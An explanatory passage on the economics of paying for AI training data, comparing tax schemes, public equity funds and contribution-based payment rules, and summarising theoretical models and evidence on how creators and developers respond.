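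In 2021, Nicholas Vincent and several colleagues recommended taxing companies according to how much they depend on public data and spending the proceeds on public goods. They suggested using a company's number of users as a rough measure of dependence. Vincent revised the idea in June 2026 as a "commons-rent tax". The tax authority would presume that part of the profit from a highly capable model came from common data, such as Wikipedia, public posts and open-source code. A company could lower its bill by showing that it had acquired data fairly and that this data had produced the model's abilities. Independent auditors would check the company's evidence, which would include records of where the data came from and experiments that changed the training mixture.

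Vincent offers 50% as a starting figure for the presumed share, without claiming that it is precise. If L makes 100, the taxable amount is 50. If L licenses C's code and shows that the code accounts for 40% of the model's abilities, the taxable amount falls to 30. At a tax rate of 50%, the licence saves L 10, so L would pay up to 10 for it even if the law let L use the code for free.

The tax therefore improves C's bargaining position without giving C a right to refuse. It also makes the developer produce the evidence, which is sensible because the developer has the training records. But L would have a reason to exaggerate the importance of licensed data and to choose experiments that favour it. The auditors would face the measurement problems that arise in any scheme that pays by contribution, although they would need figures only for broad kinds of data.

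Other proposals would give the public a stake in the companies. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz would have generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. They say this would compensate both the creators whose work the companies used without permission and the wider public whose data they took. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they also argue that the companies' high valuations depend largely on the expectation that AI will transfer wealth from workers to shareholders. This reason for public ownership would apply even to people who supplied no data, such as a call-centre worker who loses a job to AI.

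Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest scheme of this kind, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes it as a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' equity, which would go into a $7 trillion fund. That is roughly $20,600 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% a year, each person would receive about $820 annually.

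Public shares also expose the public to the developer's luck. If L is worth 100 when it hands over half its shares, the public's stake is worth 50. That stake grows to 100 if L launches at the right moment and doubles in value, and shrinks to 10 if L's value falls to 20. A levy on revenue exposes the public to less risk, because a company can have large revenues long before it makes a profit.

### The claims of people whose work was used

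An equal dividend pays the same amount to somebody whose novels trained a model and somebody who has never written anything. Under the Sanders bill, each would own a $20,600 stake if they were American. A Nigerian novelist would get nothing from the fund, however much a model had learned from their books. Vincent recognises that common data crosses borders and would prefer a global fund, but thinks linked national or regional funds are more realistic.

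Supporters of a general dividend can answer that most people's data contributes too little to measure, and that paying by measurable contribution would favour people who were lucky enough to make one. This is a good reply for search records and casual posts, but a much weaker one for a novelist or news agency with an identifiable body of work. Even if the public is treated equally, they still have a claim under Nozick's view if the developer violated their rights, and under the contribution view if their work improved the model.

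A country could pay both the contributors and the public. Ignoring other costs, suppose L pays A, B and C 30 in licence fees, which reduces L's value from 100 to 70. If the public owns half of L, it and the other shareholders each get 35 instead of 50, so the public bears half the cost of paying the contributors. A government that owned half of L would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the contributors' claims in court, or to write a copyright law that let L train on their data for free.

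## What each rule does to prices and to the supply of new work

Until now we have assumed that the reports and programs already exist, so the rules only decide who gets the money. But L will want new material for its next model, and people who know the rule will consider it when deciding what to make. Suppose each news agency has to spend 8 to supply L with another year of reports.

| Rule | Payment to each agency if both supply | Payment if only one supplies | Agencies that can cover their cost |
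|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 60 | One |
| Separate even bargains | 0 | 30 | One |
| Shapley value | 10 | 30 | Both |

The Shapley value keeps both agencies supplying the same news, at a total cost of 16 when 8 would have been enough. Under the other two rules, an agency will stay out if it expects its rival to supply the news. If both agencies expect this, L gets no news.

Economists have modelled such reactions in more detail, including their effects on the prices customers pay.

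### Paying for training data without protecting sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a site that sells creators' pictures and also offers an image generator trained on them, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The site has a stronger and a weaker creator, and customers with different tastes. A ready-made picture rarely matches a customer's taste exactly, but a generated one can.

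The site first decides whether to pay for training data. It then sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for generated ones. Creators next decide whether to stay, at some cost to themselves, and customers choose last. If the site pays for training data, creators can also opt out of training. Creators who leave take their training data with them.

Without payment for training, the site must keep the price of creators' pictures low enough for the weaker creator to sell enough to cover the cost of staying. With payment, a share of the generator's income covers that cost. The site can then raise the price of creators' pictures and steer customers to the generator.

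The next table applies the formulas to an example from the paper, scaled to 1,000 customers. Creators get 30% of the income from their own sales. In the last column, they also split 30% of the generator's income equally.

| | Before the generator | Generator, no payment for training | Generator, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated picture | – | $55 | $55 |
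| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Generator's customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's profit | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's profit | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Site's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

When the site pays for training data, the weaker creator loses every sale, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators still earn much higher profits. The total rises because generated pictures suit people's tastes better, but customers lose nearly all their gain. The site would not choose to pay in this example, so the last column would require a law. If creators' costs of staying were high enough, the site would prefer to pay, because keeping them through sales would be more expensive.

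The difference grows as the generator improves. Without payment, creators' sales stay the same, but with payment, the stronger creator also loses all sales once generated pictures match theirs in quality, and both creators then earn money only from training. Software that is harder to use would protect them somewhat, but in the example the weaker creator would sell pictures again only if writing prompts took each customer effort worth more than about $36.

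The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a site that doesn't pay creators would have less reason to protect their sales if it could keep using their old pictures forever. The model therefore fits news and renewable photo licences better than novels that a developer has already copied. It is also purely theoretical and treats the quality of creators' work as fixed. Luo and colleagues leave open whether creators would keep making new pictures after losing their customers.

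### Equal royalties and royalties by quality

In the example, the two creators share about $15,300 of the generator's income. An equal split gives each about $7,600. If the site instead divides the money by how much each creator's pictures improve the generator's quality, the stronger creator gets about $9,700 and the weaker one about $5,600. Prices and sales stay the same, because the site gives up 30% either way.

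Equal shares cover the weaker creator's cost of staying even if that creator's pictures add almost nothing to the generator's quality. Under the quality rule, the payment falls below that cost once the weaker creator's pictures improve the generator less than about a tenth as effectively as the stronger creator's. Luo and colleagues don't work out what would happen next. The site might change its prices to keep the creator, or it might lose the data.

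The generator needs both creators' pictures to serve the full range of tastes easily, and at these prices nobody would use it if either set were missing. Neither creator's data could earn anything alone, so the Shapley value would also split the generator's royalties equally. The equal split is therefore a reasonable measure of contribution here, and the quality rule underpays the weaker creator because it measures only part of what their data does.

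### Why original work suffers the larger cut

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models people who make work for a developer to train on. If developers can take everything for free, nobody in the model puts any effort into new work. Giving each creator a strong right to refuse increases effort, but it remains too low even if negotiating costs nothing.

In the economic model, a developer offers each of many creators a price per unit of effort, the creators choose how much effort to make, and the developer combines the results. The developer earns more as its AI model's answers get more accurate. Some creators share habits and mistakes, while original creators rely on them very little.

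Suppose each unit of an original writer's effort adds $100 to the developer's income. The cost of each additional unit rises steadily, so the writer supplies 40 units at a price of $40 each and 100 units at $100 each.

| Price per unit | Units of effort | Value to developer | Total payment | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| $50 | 50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
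| $60 | 60 | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 |
| $100 | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The two parties' combined gain would be largest at 100 units of effort, where the last unit costs as much as it adds. But the developer makes the most profit at 50, because getting more effort means paying a higher price for every unit.

When writers repeat one another, the first report of an event is valuable but the fiftieth is nearly worthless, so the ideal amount of effort from each writer is small. If the developer halved its purchases from these writers, it would start to lose the valuable first report too. It buys about 79% of the ideal amount from a very large group of them, compared with 50% from an original writer. If the ideal is 100 units from the original writer and 20 from each of the others, the developer gets 50 from the original writer and about 16 from each of the others.

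Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The penalty is that original writers' effort falls further below the level that would be best for everyone, even though in the example they earn $50 a unit and the others earn about $16.

The shortfall arises because the developer is the only buyer, and the overlap between writers determines who bears most of it. If several developers competed for the original writer, they would push the price above $50. The model also measures quality by closeness to a single best answer, which suits medical advice much better than poetry.

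### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then add time to the model. Ordinary creators use AI to help them write, and as it gets more accurate, they rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Old data gradually loses its value, so the developer has to keep buying new data. The developer offers everyone the same price and considers only its immediate profit.

Suppose a unit of original work is worth $100, a unit of ordinary work is worth almost nothing because the developer already has so much of it, and a tenth of active creators are original. If the developer can't tell original work from ordinary work, it will pay at most $10 a unit, the value of an average purchase. Original creators with better opportunities elsewhere may then leave. A more accurate model makes this worse by making ordinary work more repetitive.

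If all the original creators left, no amount of ordinary work could raise the model's accuracy above a certain ceiling. For example, a million guidebooks that repeat the same wrong opening time would not correct the error. This "curse of precision" means a good model can reduce the supply of the original work its accuracy depends on.

The exit of original creators is the weakest step in the argument. Dai and colleagues suppose that all of them leave, but they also assume that ordinary creators respond more strongly to price, so a falling price should drive out a larger share of ordinary creators than of original ones. Dai and colleagues also note that a developer able to pay original creators a separate price would keep them. The originality penalty arises when the developer knows exactly who is original, so better measurement could remove the curse but not the penalty.

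Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In Gans's model, people contribute to a shared resource, such as a question-and-answer forum, for their own reasons. AI trained on their contributions produces similar ones, which gives people more reason to supply those that take more effort, and the combined quality rises. The conclusion may differ because these contributors are volunteers, who can fill the gaps that AI leaves even if nobody pays them.

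Both models are theoretical, and the evidence on sameness is mixed. Easily made work can multiply quickly. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that people uploaded more than 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, a number that photographers took 20 years to reach with photos. But this does not show that original photographers left or that image models got worse. Roberts and colleagues' experiments, in which a model's rewrites of scarce text improved training, also count against a general decline.

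### What the intermediary's bargaining power changes

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators. Creators would put in the ideal effort if the developer paid them the full $100 a unit, but the developer would then make no profit and might refuse the contract. The contract therefore adds a fixed payment, which can go in either direction without changing the reward for another unit of effort.

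At 100 units, the original writer's work is worth $10,000 and costs the writer $5,000, which leaves a surplus of $5,000. The intermediary and the developer divide that surplus by Nash bargaining, adjusted for their relative power. The figures ignore the intermediary's own costs.

| Arrangement | Units of effort | Writer's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer sells alone | 50 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
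| Intermediary has no bargaining power | 100 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Intermediary has a quarter of the power | 100 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| Equal power | 100 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Intermediary has all the power | 100 | $5,000 | $0 |

Bargaining power affects who gets the surplus but not how much work the writer does. With equal power, the writer earns twice as much as before and the developer loses nothing. If an intermediary had less than a quarter of the power, the writer would be worse off than when selling alone and would have a reason to quit.

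The contract might look strange to the creators it is meant to help, because it charges them a fee. With equal power, the writer would earn $10,000 for the work, minus a fixed charge of $2,500. Dai and colleagues reject a version in which the developer runs the scheme, partly because creators would distrust a buyer that charged them a fee. Creators might also distrust an intermediary that charged one.

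To divide the creators' money, the intermediary models everyone's effort growing together from nothing to its full level, and credits each person with the value they add along the way. This method is related to the Shapley value, and it favours original work. But the intermediary has to know everyone's effort, costs and originality. Dai and colleagues assume it does, and describe the proposal as a benchmark, not a finished policy.

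People also have reasons to misstate their costs. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, treat payments as compensation for costs that only the data owners know. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* reports that neither leave-one-out nor Shapley payments ensure that owners report those costs honestly, and adapts auction rules that do. Suppose L needs news from only one agency, and supplying it would cost A 2 and B 5. Under one such rule, L buys from A and pays 5, the highest cost A could have claimed and still won the sale. A gains nothing by exaggerating, and L gets the news from the cheaper source.

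### Underpayment and the loss of sellers

*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which people prepare data for developers, such as answers to medical exam questions. Everybody knows how much each dataset would improve each developer's model. Sellers set their prices first, then developers buy the datasets that are worth the price to them and within their budgets. A seller's best price is always the most that one of the developers would pay. If L is the only buyer and can afford it, C would charge 40, its leave-one-out value.

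In the simulations, sellers who get less than this "fairshare" price may leave for good. Each period, the chance that a seller stays equals the price received divided by the fairshare price. At half the fairshare price, only one seller in 16 would remain after four periods, on average. Even at 99% of it, only about 37% would remain after 100 periods. A developer that underpays therefore saves money at first but eventually runs out of data.

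Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the fairshare price is also best for a developer that cares enough about the future. The proof requires the price to leave the developer some gain. If C charges L the full 40, L gains nothing from the code and has no reason to care whether C stays. With one buyer, the fairshare price leaves a gain only if the buyer's budget is smaller than the data's value. In one simulation, the data was worth 2 and the budget was 1. A very low price was best for the developer over a single period, but the fairshare price of 1 was best over five.

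Their main experiment has ten sellers and two developers, one with a larger budget than the other. In each of 100 periods, sellers offer datasets of 300 examples. The researchers used small open models to calculate the value of the data and compared four ways of setting prices.

| Price | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairshare | Sellers earn most and stay. The richer developer does best in the long run. |
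| Half the fairshare price | Sellers leave. |
| Random, below the fairshare price | Sellers leave. |
| Fixed at 10% of the data's average value | Developers gain at first, then run short of data. |

Tests with mathematics and physical reasoning gave similar results. These experiments used real training data, but the researchers wrote the rule that makes underpaid sellers leave. The simulation can show how much harm such departures would do, but not whether real sellers would leave if underpaid. In a real market, newcomers might also replace those who leave.

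In a separate experiment, developers bought 2,000 and then 4,000 examples, using different methods to judge their value. Scoring the examples generally produced better models than assigning them random or constant values. The method with the best balance of cost and performance agreed only moderately with a more direct test of each example, with correlations of 0.54 in mathematics and 0.42 in physical reasoning. Errors in attribution would therefore carry over into the prices, and some sellers of good examples would be underpaid.

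### How creators and websites have reacted

The best evidence that contributors withdraw comes from the photo site Unsplash, which released 25,000 of their images for commercial AI research in 2020. Photographers whose work was in the collection went on to upload about 40% fewer new images than similar photographers whose work was not, and they were more likely to leave the site, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Professional and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs.

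This fits the concern that the best suppliers leave first. However, the researchers did not ask the photographers why they left, and they compared people whose work was used with people whose work wasn't, rather than paid contributors with unpaid ones. Image generators were not yet in wide use when Unsplash released the collection, so the photographers seem more likely to have left because they objected to the use itself than because they lost sales. If so, payment might have kept some of them, but others might have wanted only the chance to refuse.

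Other creators have reduced what the public can see. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* describes a survey in which members of the AOP, a photographers' association, had removed many pictures from their websites, which the association attributes to fear of scraping. The immediate effect is to reduce access to existing work, not the production of new work. Dai and colleagues also cite studies finding that traffic to Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared and that Google's AI summaries drew readers away from publishers. Paying for training data would not bring those readers back, and in Luo and colleagues' model it would drive more customers away.

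There is much less evidence on what payments do. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Chief Says AI Needs Photographers to Survive* (2024) reports that Shutterstock's fund pays contributors whose work the company used to develop image generators. Luo and colleagues modeled their revenue split on this fund, but a payment scheme shows little about supply unless somebody compares how much contributors upload with how much they would have uploaded without the scheme.

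Prices seem to be increasingly tied to use. Quartz reports that the first licensing deals mostly had flat annual fees, and that publishers now also get paid when AI systems fetch their content to answer a question. Reddit has discussed a deal with Google and OpenAI under which it would earn more as its posts became more valuable to their answers. This resembles fairshare pricing, but Reddit can negotiate such terms because it controls a large collection that is hard to replace.

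### Large and small developers

A requirement to pay could also affect which companies can build models. Luo and colleagues' model has only one site and Dai and colleagues' only one developer, so neither can show how payment affects entry. In the fairshare experiment, the developer with the smaller budget did worse at first than it would have with lower prices, because it couldn't afford much of the data that higher prices kept on the market. Higher prices benefited it only later, so they would do little for a start-up that runs out of money in its first year.

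Sellers' pricing can shut small developers out. Suppose an archive is worth 100 to a large developer and 30 to a small one. Its owner would earn 60 by selling to both at a price of 30, but 100 by selling only to the large developer at a price of 100, so the owner picks the higher price.

A royalty avoids this problem. If each developer pays 20% of what the archive adds, the large one pays 20 and the small one pays 6, and both can use the archive. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a royalty version of their scheme for developers that are short of cash or unsure how well their models will do. But the archive would need a 77% royalty from both developers to match the 100 it can get from a single sale, so an owner free to set its own terms would often prefer the high price. A collecting society or legislature that wants small developers to survive has good reason to set the charge as a percentage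 of revenue.

Large developers may also find it easier to avoid paying. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher and an AI company that compete for the same readers. The publisher first decides how much of its material to share, and the AI company can then hire experts to produce the rest. In the paper's example, scaled so that the readers are worth 100 in total, the experts would cost 32.

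| Arrangement | Publisher gets | AI company gets |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing, AI company hires experts | 0 | 68 |
| Publisher shares 68% and pays the AI company 6.8 | 25.2 | 74.8 |
| Publisher shares 68% and the AI company pays 6.8 | 38.8 | 61.2 |

The publisher is willing to pay the AI company to take its material. Once the company has 68% of it, hiring experts would add too little to be worthwhile, so the publisher keeps some of its readers. Taitler and colleagues find that both sides gain only when the publisher pays.

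If the law required this AI company to pay the publisher, the company would hire the experts instead, and the publisher would get nothing. The example is theoretical and assumes that experts could replace everything the publisher has, which is plausible for textbook explanations but not for a newspaper's interviews. A start-up that can't spend 32 on experts would have to pay the publisher or do without the data, so a payment rule that covers only existing works would burden it more than a company that can hire them.
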